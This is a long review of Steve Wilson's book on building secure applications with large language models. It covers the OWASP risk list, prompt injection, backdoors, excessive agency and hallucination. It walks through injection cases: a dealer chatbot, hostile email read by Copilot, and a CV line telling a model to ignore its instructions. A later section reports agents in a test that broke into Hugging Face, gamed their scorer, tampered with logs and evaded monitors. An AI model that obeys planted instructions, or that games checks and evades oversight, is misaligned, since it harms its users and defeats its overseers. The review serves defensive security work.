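# Steve Wilson's The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security

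## How the book came about, how it is organised, and why it opens with Tay

*The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* is a 200-page book by Steve Wilson, a software executive, on how to build secure applications on top of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text by predicting what comes next; ChatGPT runs on one. O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books, released it in September 2024. Wilson covers only LLMs, not the wider field of AI security.

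The book discusses two kinds of attack from the first chapter onwards. Prompt injection is text written to make an LLM act against its developer's intentions. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model behaves badly later.

### From a ChatGPT draft to a book

Wilson came to the subject through software products, not AI research. In AI or Not's *Steve Wilson and Pamela Isom*, a podcast interview recorded a month after the book's launch, he said he had founded an AI company with a few friends in 1992. They sold some products, but computers were weak and the work was hard, and he moved to the World Wide Web when it arrived. He was an early member of the Sun Microsystems team that developed Java, then spent a couple of decades on developer tools and cloud computing, including time at Oracle and Citrix. He returned to AI because of ChatGPT. By then he was chief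 product officer of Contrast Security, a cybersecurity company, and he wanted to know what it meant for his own field.

In the book's second chapter, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls that in the spring of 2023 he found a fair amount of research on AI security in general but hardly any organised work on LLMs. He collected the papers and blog posts that did exist and had ChatGPT summarise them. Then he gave it a few entries from the current list of the ten main web vulnerabilities and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in the same format.

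That web list belongs to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write security guidance for software developers. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the list's first version in 2001, when most developers had little idea how to secure a web application. Williams was the obvious person to read Wilson's draft, and he was easy to reach because he was also Contrast Security's chief technology officer. Wilson sent it to him without mentioning that a machine had written most of it, to find out whether it looked novel and worth pursuing. Williams encouraged him.

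This was an ironic beginning for a list that would warn developers about overreliance, meaning trusting a model's output more than its reliability warrants. The account in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* (2023) has Wilson working alone on version 0.1 over one weekend and does not mention ChatGPT. A great deal of human work followed. OWASP's board approved the project in May 2023, and Wilson's announcement, which OWASP (2023) posted on 23 May, invited anyone interested to a kick-off call eight days later. He expected perhaps ten volunteers, but hundreds signed up in the first week.

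The volunteers brainstormed for a month and, by OWASP's count, wrote up 43 threats. They cut these to ten over several rounds of voting, and a sub-team then revised each entry and released it for public review. Version 1.0 appeared on 1 August 2023 and ranked the ten risks by how critical the volunteers thought they were. In order, the risks were prompt injection, applications that accept a model's output without checking it, poisoned training data, attacks that overload a model, weak points in the supply chain, leaks of sensitive information, badly designed plugins, excessive agency (giving an LLM more permissions, functions or freedom to act than its task needs), overreliance, and theft of the model.

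O'Reilly's description of the book credits the OWASP list to more than 400 industry experts. That was roughly the size of the whole community at the time, but Infosecurity Magazine reported only a little over 100 active contributors and a core team of 15. OWASP published the third version of the list on 4 August 2026, with prompt injection still in first place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

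Wilson says in ITSPmagazine's *Book*, a podcast interview with Sean Martin, that a couple of months into the project someone at O'Reilly sent him an unsolicited email asking whether he wanted to write a book on the subject. He spent the next twelve months on it, and by publication he had moved to Exabeam, another security company, as chief product officer. He also wanted to write the book because a large audience had learned from the list what could go wrong but not enough about what to do, and because he thought security worries were now "scaring people away from putting any of this stuff into production". Many chief information security officers had banned LLMs at work.

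The book is therefore a companion to the list, written while Wilson was still leading the OWASP project. It is not an official OWASP product, as Help Net Security's review, *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, points out. Unlike the list, which volunteers voted on, the book presents Wilson's own judgements.

### Three parts, twelve chapters, almost no code

Wilson describes the structure to Martin as three parts: the technology, the vulnerabilities, and what he calls answers.

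The opening part gives readers a common starting point. Chapter 1, "Chatbots Breaking Bad", is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016. Chapter 2 covers the making of the OWASP list, and chapter 3 describes how LLM applications fit together and where their trust boundaries lie. A trust boundary is a line where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees, and where the data should be checked.

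The middle chapters discuss the vulnerabilities one by one, at far more length than a top-ten list allows. Chapter 4 is "Prompt Injection". The chapters after it cover models that disclose sensitive information, hallucination (false or invented output that a model presents as fact), excessive agency and unchecked output, attacks that run up a company's computing bill or copy its model, and the supply chain of third-party models, data and plugins.

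The last part begins oddly, with Wilson analysing the plots of two science-fiction films, *Independence Day* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as security failures in chapter 10, "Learning from Future History". Although it comes near the end of the book, this is also the first chapter to go through the ten risks on the OWASP list in order. Chapter 2 describes how the volunteers made the list but not what is in it. Chapter 11 covers the development process, including testing, monitoring and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Chapter 12, "A Practical Framework for Responsible AI Security", ends with a checklist that Wilson calls RAISE.

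Wilson originally had software developers in mind, and O'Reilly grades the book "intermediate to advanced", but he ended up writing for a more mixed group. Some of his readers are application security people who need to learn how LLMs work. Others have worked on AI for years, but only on back-office systems that no outside user touched, so they have never had to think about a hostile user. He also addresses product managers, because he regards several of the risks as product decisions. For example, an assistant that suggests share trades and one that executes them may run on the same model, so somebody has to decide how much freedom to give it.

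The book has very little code for a developer's playbook; "almost none", Wilson says. He says he concentrated on concepts because developers use so many programming interfaces, frameworks and languages that samples in any one of them would help few readers. He does show where a developer would add simple defences, and he warns that hand-written pattern matching cannot really interpret what goes into or comes out of an LLM. Focusing on concepts was probably the right choice for a book on tools that change every few months, but readers have to turn those concepts into working software themselves.

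### What happened to Tay

Wilson opens with Tay, which failed more than six years before ChatGPT was released, to show that these problems are not new and will be hard to fix permanently. Tay is a good example because Microsoft was rich and experienced and had tested the product, yet still lost control of it in less than a day.

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing team built Tay both to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to study conversational understanding. It imitated the language of a 19-year-old American woman on Twitter, Snapchat and other social apps. People could ask it for a joke, a story or a horoscope, play games with it, or send it a picture to comment on. According to *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, Microsoft first trained it on curated, anonymised public data and on material written by professional comedians. Tay was then meant to keep learning from the people who talked to it.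 Microsoft advertised this on Tay's website with the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

Tay went live on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Within hours somebody posted a link to its Twitter account on the forum 4chan and urged other users to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay made this easy because it would repeat whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". It was also taking in what people said to it, and Wilson writes that it began to produce similar material unprompted. EWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported the same sequence at the time, with Tay first parroting users and then making offensive conversation of its own.

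Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours. That Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He said that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay "under a variety of conditions" and had expected wider interaction to improve it. He also said that Tay would return only when the company was "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent". According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally re-released the bot five days later, on 30 March, while testing it, and Tay posted some tweets about drugs. Wilson leaves out this second episode, though it would have helped his case.

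Wilson appears to get one detail wrong. He writes that it came out in 2019 that the singer Taylor Swift had sued Microsoft over the name "Tay". The story surfaced that year in a memoir by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, but as it is usually told, Swift's lawyers only sent a letter objecting to the name. The detail doesn't affect Wilson's argument, but his book is not a reliable source for it.

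### Was it prompt injection?

Wilson puts Tay under two headings from the OWASP list, prompt injection and data poisoning. In chapter 4, he calls it the first high-profile example of "what we now call prompt injection".

Nobody called the attack on Tay prompt injection in 2016. The term is usually credited to the programmer Simon Willison, who used it in September 2022 for attacks on applications built on the model GPT-3. An event can be an example of something named later, so the mechanism is a bigger difficulty for the label than the date. Wilson explains prompt injection by comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the application executes them. In the definitions that OWASP (2023) published for version 1.0 of the list, direct injections similarly "overwrite system prompts", the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.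 A user who typed "repeat after me" did not overwrite any instructions. Wilson himself describes the command as a feature embedded in Tay's programming, and if he is right, Tay repeated slurs because Microsoft had built it to repeat things. This is abuse of a legitimate function, and Microsoft's spokesperson described it similarly to eWeek, as a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

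Wilson could point to the looser definition he gives in chapter 1, which Tay does fit because it covers any crafty input that manipulates a model into unintended actions. But almost any misuse of any chatbot fits it too. A definition that wide no longer distinguishes what he finds novel about prompt injection in chapter 4, which is how hard it is to spot the hostile instruction on its way in.

Data poisoning fits Tay much better. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its users' messages, a crowd agreed to send it hateful ones, and Tay then produced hateful posts that no one had told it to repeat. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* also describes Tay using people's responses to refine its conversational model. It is unclear how much of the damage came from poisoning. Wilson doesn't say how many tweets Tay echoed and how many it composed itself, and since Tay ran for less than a day, the echo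 command could account for many of the worst.

Whether Tay's failure counts as prompt injection matters because the remedies differ. Microsoft could have quickly removed an echo command, and it could have stopped Tay from learning from strangers or had someone check the material first. Developers have no such simple fix for prompt injection in a modern LLM. Tay is therefore good evidence for one of Wilson's main themes, that developers should not trust user input, but weaker evidence that prompt injection, which tops the OWASP list, has been around since 2016.

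### Lee Luda and the incidents after it

Wilson's next example is Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, which he says was offered through Facebook's messenger in 2021. Scatter Lab trained it on billions of real chat messages and presented it as a 20-year-old female friend. The company wanted people to prefer it to a human conversation partner, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days. By then it was also making abusive and offensive statements, and Scatter Lab shut it down.

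In chapter 1, Wilson presents the Lee Luda case as a repeat of Tay. The two are similar, but Lee Luda also disclosed personal details from the private conversations in its training data, a problem Wilson returns to in his chapter on sensitive information. Trolls didn't need to plant this material, because the company had trained the model on it. South Korea's privacy regulator reportedly fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won (a little over $90,000) in April 2021 for its handling of the data.

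Around these two cases Wilson sets a run of shorter ones. Amazon dropped an internal recruiting tool that had become prejudiced against women, an episode he dates to 2018. Samantha, a chatbot that the independent developer Jason Rohrer built on GPT-3, was gone in 2021 after making sexual advances to users. For 2023 and 2024 he has seven entries, among them Samsung's ban on ChatGPT after a leak of its intellectual property, hackers exploiting insecure code that LLMs had written, sanctions against lawyers who cited invented cases, an airline's liability for its chatbot's bad information, and a Google search feature that recommended glue on pizza. (He also has the US Federal Trade Commission suing OpenAI. The commission is known to have opened an investigation in 2023, and "sued" again seems too strong.)

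Wilson infers an "exponential increase in significant incidents" from these cases and concludes that the problem is getting more acute as adoption grows. A hand-picked set of about a dozen cases is too little evidence for that. The cases also differ in kind. A biased recruiting tool, an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot and an organised attack on Twitter have different causes and different fixes. Use also grew enormously in the same period. Lee Luda's 750,000 users were remarkable in 2021, and ChatGPT passed 100 million within about two months of its launch, so the number of incidents could rise steeply even while each conversation became safer. The absolute number is now large, and OWASP (2026) drew on research into thousands of real-world incidents for the 2026 edition of its list. Wilson's examples do support well his more modest claim that these problems went unsolved in the years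 between Tay and ChatGPT, and that claim is enough to justify the chapters that follow.

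## Trust boundaries and the model as an untrusted component

Wilson's main design advice is to treat the LLM as an untrusted component, even though the developer chose it. The software around the model has to check the model's inputs and outputs, and limit the harm it can do when those checks fail.

### Where data crosses a boundary

In the kind of application Wilson outlines on AI or Not, the model receives data from several sources. Users send it text and, increasingly, audio and video. The surrounding software may add documents fetched from the web or the company's files. Training data went in before anybody used the application. Developers also connect the model to internal databases and to tools, which are programs it can call to, for example, send an email or issue a refund. The model's answer goes back to the user.

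Suppose a shop builds a customer-service assistant on this plan. A customer's message may contain an attack, so the software should screen it and never give it the same authority as the developer's instructions. Documents the assistant fetches are riskier than they look because strangers may have written them. If the assistant looks up product reviews, anyone who can post a review can get text into the model's input. The shop can restrict which sources the assistant fetches from and switch off powerful tools while the model is working on outsiders' text.

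Developers need to check training data before training starts, because what a model has learned is hard to remove. Wilson worries that an attacker could use contaminated data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. He has the same worry about the model itself, which a company may rent from a supplier or download from Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

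When the assistant draws on the internal databases, it may show one customer another's orders. Telling the model to keep them private is a weak defence. It is safer for ordinary software to look up records with the customer's own permissions, so that the model never receives anything the customer isn't allowed to see. Ordinary software should also check each call to a tool, for example by confirming that a refund does not exceed the price paid. The model's answer may also contain a link or code that harms whoever opens it. WithSecure's *LLM application security canvas* advises developers to accept only the formats they expect, and to block links and scripts unless they appear on an approved list.

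Adam Shostack, who writes and teaches about threat modelling (working out in advance how somebody might attack a system), has dropped the word "trust" from "trust boundary". In Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, he says that some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant and stayed stuck, while almost everyone understands "boundary". Wilson's advice not to trust the model can cause similar confusion, because readers may wonder why anyone would build on a component they don't trust. Wilson means that the model can do useful work, but the system's safety shouldn't depend on the model behaving well.

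Shostack also notes that people use "boundary" for three things: a place in a design, the policy that applies there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. This distinction is helpful for LLMs because a developer can easily draw a line on a diagram and write a policy into the model's instructions without building anything that enforces it.

### Why prompt injection is harder to stop than SQL injection

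Most of these checks are familiar from web security. Screening the text that goes into the model is much harder, and Wilson explains why in chapter 4 by contrasting prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database instructions into a field such as a "name" box, and a careless program pastes them straight into a database command. Wilson says these instructions are relatively easy to spot on the way in. Names don't usually contain database commands. But a prompt injection consists of ordinary language, which the application is built to accept. "The manager says to ignore the usual policy and refund me" could be an attack or a truthful message from a customer.

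In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a deeper account of this contrast, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It explains that the proper fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then cannot execute the text, whatever it contains, so nobody has to detect malicious input.

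LLMs have no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any fetched documents reach the model as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks an LLM to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The line is data to the recruiter, but the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give their instructions priority. David C accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder, but they only change the odds of what the model predicts. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

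David C's explanation is better than Wilson's. If the only difficulty were spotting hostile text, a good enough detector would solve the problem, and developers could reasonably wait for one. Wilson also slightly understates how hard SQL injection was to bring under control. David C says that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and that better defaults made them rare only after years of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add LLMs to most of their software.

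He also calls the comparison dangerous, because web security specialists who hear "injection" tend to assume that a similar fix exists. Course slides from UT Austin still use it, presenting prompt injection as an old class of bug on a new surface, alongside SQL injection. The comparison describes the cause fairly, since in both cases untrusted input reaches software that acts on it, but it could mislead students about the fix.

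Newer models have the same underlying problem. *Beyond guardrails*, published by the software company Red Hat in August 2026, still describes LLMs as structurally unable to separate an administrator's guidelines from other input. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," the security expert Bruce Schneier writes in a passage reprinted in *Agentic AI and Security*.

### The car dealer and the inbox

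Direct prompt injection needs no technical skill. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, began playing with its customer-service chatbot. Wilson recounts that they got it to sell other companies' cars and then to "sell them a car for a dollar". The user who got the dollar offer had told the bot to agree with anything a customer said and to call every answer legally binding.

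The dealer's chatbot could only produce text, so it did not actually sell a car, and the dealer suffered little beyond embarrassment. If the developer had connected the bot to the dealer's ordering system, the same message might have created a real order.

Indirect injection is more worrying because the attacker doesn't need access to the application. Wilson's example on AI or Not is Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and help act on it. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the user asks for help with the inbox and Copilot processes the message, it may follow those instructions, collect data from the user's mailbox or Office 365 account, and send it to the attacker.

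### Between a confused deputy and a sleeper agent

Security specialists call a program in Copilot's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate permissions, and an outsider tricks it into using them on the outsider's behalf. The sender of the email has no access to the mailbox, but Copilot does. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because he thinks their confusability is permanent.

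Wilson tells developers to treat an LLM as "somewhere in between a confused deputy and an enemy sleeper agent". A sleeper agent is a spy who lives as an ordinary citizen until ordered to act. The equivalent LLM is one that somebody corrupted before the developer obtained it, and that works normally until a trigger appears.

Screening the input gives a confused deputy some protection, but it does little about a sleeper agent, because the trigger could be an innocent-looking phrase known only to whoever planted it. Limiting what the model can do helps in both cases. *Why Principle of Least Privilege Matters More Than Ever*, from the security company LevelBlue, recommends running models downloaded from the internet with the lowest privileges available.

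From his rule, Wilson concludes that developers should assume everything entering the model is bad data, and therefore that everything leaving it may be bad too. He calls for a new form of zero trust, a network security principle under which a system trusts no user, device or component by default and checks every request. In O'Reilly's 2025 podcast *Securing AI with Steve Wilson*, he says developers should put guardrails (software that checks or restricts what goes in and what comes out) on the input but assume they will fail. Developers therefore also need guardrails on the output to catch data the application should not disclose. He adds that they should not give the model unsafe data in the first place.

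That last step applies least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. Developers often break this rule by accident. SC Media describes a plugin for reading a user's inbox that can also send and delete messages. The assistant only needs to read messages, and an attacker who gets instructions into an email can exploit its ability to send and delete them.

David C passes on a stricter version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an LLM is processing someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. No one would let a stranger search the company's mailboxes, so an LLM handling a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either. Developers can enforce this rule in ordinary software without first deciding whether the email is hostile.

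### From giving advice to taking action

A design decision that gives a model excessive agency can turn the model's mistake into a disaster. Wilson's example is a share-trading assistant whose first version only suggests trades. Users like it and soon ask why it can't execute the trades for them, and the product team agrees.

If the assistant only gives advice, a bad suggestion costs nothing unless the investor accepts it. An assistant that can trade can lose a great deal of money before anyone looks. Letting it trade also makes prompt injection more valuable to an attacker. Suppose the assistant reads company news, and somebody plants an instruction in an article telling it to buy a worthless share. If it can trade, it buys the share instead of just making an odd recommendation.

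Wilson's principles allow versions in between. The assistant could prepare an order and leave the investor to confirm it. It could trade alone below a daily limit that the broker's software enforces, with a person approving anything above it. It doesn't need to withdraw money, so the developer should not give it that ability.

Wilson's extreme example, from his science-fiction chapter, is HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has a perfect record, but it kills the hibernating crew members by turning off their life support. Wilson focuses more on why anybody gave HAL control of life support than on why it went wrong. He argues that any system will eventually make a mistake, so he regards giving HAL that control as a product management decision.

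HAL also works as an example of a supply chain failure. The two astronauts who are awake did not build HAL and rely on its makers' record. They also don't know that officials on Earth have told it the mission's secret purpose, and the sequel explains that HAL broke down because it was ordered to conceal this. The other film, *Independence Day*, shows the danger of trusting whatever comes from inside, as the heroes fly a captured alien ship into the mothership and upload a virus to its computers.

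These stories illustrate such failures but don't show how likely they are. Still, Wilson's emphasis on excessive agency has held up well. The risk ranked eighth on the first OWASP list, and ReversingLabs reports that it rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third in 2026.

### What the rule costs

Wilson agrees that filters miss things. On the O'Reilly podcast he says that attackers can send injections through images, emojis and foreign languages, and that smarter models have more problems with prompt injection. A year earlier, on AI or Not, he had said that new models were getting better at resisting it, though hackers were easily keeping up. Both statements could be true, because a model can get better at ignoring crude attacks while also understanding more languages and formats, which give attackers more places to hide an instruction.

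Blocking known phrases is a particularly weak defense. David C points out that a filter can reject "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can say the same thing in endless other ways. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) concludes that guardrails are statistical and that attackers can get past every one of them. He would keep them as an extra layer behind firmer controls.

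Fixed rules on output are more predictable, but they fail too. Willison describes a leak in which an attacker gets a model to produce a web address containing a secret. If the user's software loads that address, the secret goes to the attacker's server. A list of approved websites is meant to prevent this, but Microsoft 365 Copilot's list included every address under the Teams domain, and a researcher found one that forwarded requests elsewhere.

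A tighter list would have stopped that leak, but tight filters can also block useful functions. The shop's assistant can do without scripts and outside links, but a programming assistant has to write scripts, and a research assistant needs to link to its sources. The privilege rule has the same drawback. A user might want an assistant to read an invitation and add the event to the calendar, but under the strict rule it can't touch the calendar because an outsider wrote the invitation.

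The developer can avoid this by having the user confirm the entry. Confirming one invitation is quick, but an agent (an LLM system that works through many steps towards a goal) may take hundreds of actions in one task. If a person has to approve them all, the agent saves little time. People also start approving constant requests without reading them, which is a form of overreliance. Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

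Wilson's company, Exabeam, has dealt with these drawbacks by keeping its agents narrow. In SecureW2's *‘Be Water’* (2026), an interview from August, he says that Exabeam has been selling tightly scoped agents for 18 months and has gradually widened what they may do. He adds that even the most robust general-purpose agents do badly on his security checks, because they are meant to do anything and have access to everything. This seems the most serious practical limit on his rule, since it suits applications with a defined task and many companies now want agents without one.

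### Agents that nobody attacked

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of Greenblatt and investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) had used an unsanctioned channel. Agents had also worked together for days on ways to make the scoring program accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

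Neither half of Wilson's rule quite describes this. The agents went much too far in pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them, and the investigators did not trace the behaviour to a backdoor or to an outsider who had tricked them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern more widely, in which agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

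Wilson's practical advice still holds, because a limit on access works regardless of why the model misbehaves. But a design with one model in the middle has no boundary between that model and other agents, so the advice needs to be extended to cover the boundaries between agents, which failed in July. Shostack + Friends attribute the Hugging Face break-in partly to OpenAI's failure to consider how to make its boundaries work. The checks also have to be placed where an agent can't alter them. METR found that monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled.

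For agents like these, an insider with wide access is arguably a better comparison than a sleeper agent, because it covers honest mistakes and excessive zeal as well as betrayal, and because companies already have procedures for insiders.

Wilson has taken a similar approach to agents since the book. In Alice's *Securing Agentic AI*, he describes his work at Exabeam monitoring what agents do, much as he monitors employees. He also told SecureW2 that a coding agent should have its own credentials instead of using the developer's. Otherwise the company can't tell which of them did what, or give the agent narrower access than the developer has.

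## Hallucination and overreliance

An LLM can do damage without being attacked if somebody acts on a false statement it produces. In chapter 6, "Do Language Models Dream of Electric Sheep?", Wilson distinguishes hallucination, the model's error, from overreliance, the misplaced trust that makes the error harmful. For example, a chatbot may hallucinate a court case, but the harm occurs only when a lawyer trusts the chatbot and cites the case in a brief.

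A company that rents its model can do little about how often the model hallucinates, but it decides what to use the answers for. This is why Wilson regards overreliance as a product manager's problem. He told Martin that the question is whether the team has designed a system whose capabilities fit the model's actual reliability. A model that is wrong one time in fifty is fine for suggesting café names but unacceptable for calculating drug doses. The product manager chooses the use and decides how the application tells users how much they can rely on an answer.

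The connection to security is less obvious here. *LLM09*, the entry on overreliance in OWASP's first list, gives some reasons for it. Programmers may accept insecure code because an assistant wrote it, and somebody could feed misleading material to a news organisation that relies on an LLM to write its articles. In both cases an attacker benefits because people skipped a check they would once have made. Wilson's decision to treat overreliance as a security problem is easy to defend in those cases, but harder when a customer gets a wrong answer about a fare, which looks like an ordinary product quality problem.

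### Why models make things up

In a passage that Isom read back to him on AI or Not, Wilson explains that LLMs work by "pattern matching and statistical extrapolation rather than factual verification". A model trained on thousands of court opinions has learned that a citation includes party names, a volume number, a court and a year. It can produce a new citation that fits this pattern without looking up the case.

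Wilson compares an LLM to a pupil called to the whiteboard for a closed-book test. A pupil who can't remember the answer works forward from whatever he remembers, and sometimes reaches a well-reasoned answer that is completely wrong. Developers train an LLM on the whole internet and then give it closed-book tests, so he thinks nobody should be surprised by the results. He advises making the test open-book wherever possible, by giving the model the relevant text along with the question.

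A year after the book came out, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also compared models to students in an exam, but they attributed much of the problem to how answers are marked. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They start with pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Wilson had mentioned noise in the training data as a source of wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if the text were error-free.

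Their proof links producing a statement to judging whether a statement is valid, which is an easier task. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small, they show that:

error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging them

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned somebody's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after pretraining.

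Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it often fails to because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

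They propose that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure breaks even (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0), and a less confident one scores better by abstaining. They want this rule in the mainstream benchmarks because adding a few special hallucination tests won't change much while developers compete on all the others.

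The two explanations are compatible, since Wilson's comparison explains why a model lacks the right answer and Kalai and colleagues explain why it guesses anyway. They show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much of the hallucination in real products comes from that scoring. Their argument is still useful to Wilson's readers, because a developer can't rewrite the industry's benchmarks but can easily penalise wrong answers in the company's own tests.

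### The lawyers and the airline

Two cases that Wilson lists in his first chapter show who pays when somebody relies on a false answer.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it fabricated several of the cases he cited. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the reply for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, quotes Schwartz as explaining, "I just never thought it could be made up."

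Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it either. When the court demanded copies, the two lawyers filed excerpts of the fake opinions, and they did not begin to admit the truth until late May. Judge P. Kevin Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and held their firm jointly responsible. He ordered the lawyers and the firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

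Overreliance explains the original filing, but the penalty was due in large part to what the lawyers did afterwards. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's challenge. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, rather than directly on ChatGPT, so a warning on ChatGPT's screen would not have reached him.

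The airline case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a policy page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot.

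Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, called that "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

Castel expected lawyers to check their sources, but Rivers found Moffatt's trust in the chatbot reasonable and saw no reason why people should have to check one part of a website against another. If other courts take the same view, companies won't be able to dismiss overreliance as the user's mistake, which supports Wilson's argument that the product's designers have to deal with it.

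The case is weaker evidence about hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt consulted the chatbot almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it may well have been an older system repeating an answer that an employee had written. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* nevertheless uses the case as an example of an LLM producing false information.

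### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public repositories where almost anyone can upload. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a plausibly named package that doesn't exist. If an attacker publishes malicious code under that name, the next programmer who follows the recommendation installs it. OWASP describes attackers experimenting with popular assistants to find the invented names that come up most often.

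In a large study published in 2025, academic researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models did not, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The models produced 205,474 different invented names. The researchers also reran prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each, and 43% of the names came back every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because the attacker has to know in advance which name to register. The models were already ageing when the study came out, so its rates are a poor guide to the assistants programmers use now.

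In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) thinks programmers worry too much about invented code. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with an error when it runs. The programmer can then fix the mistake or feed the error back to the model, and coding agents do this on their own. He is much more concerned about code that runs but does the wrong thing, especially since an LLM's clear names and tidy comments make it look trustworthy.

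Willison is right about invented functions, and about invented packages that nobody has registered. But once an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without the error he relies on, and its malicious code may run before anyone has tested the program. Checking that the package exists doesn't help either. A company can let programmers and agents install only from an approved list, or hold back new packages from unknown publishers until somebody has looked at them.

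### RAG, with one question worked through

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is Wilson's main way of turning a closed-book test into an open-book one. The software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model with the user's question, such as an airline customer's "I flew to a funeral last week. Can I still claim the bereavement fare?"

Without RAG, the model answers from what it learned in training. Some airlines accept late claims, so "yes, within 90 days" is a plausible continuation whatever this airline's policy is. With RAG, the software first searches the airline's own documents, usually by converting the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picking the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It finds the sentence that rules out claims after travel and places it in the model's input, with an instruction to answer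 only from the supplied text. The model can then answer "no" by restating that sentence, and link to the policy.

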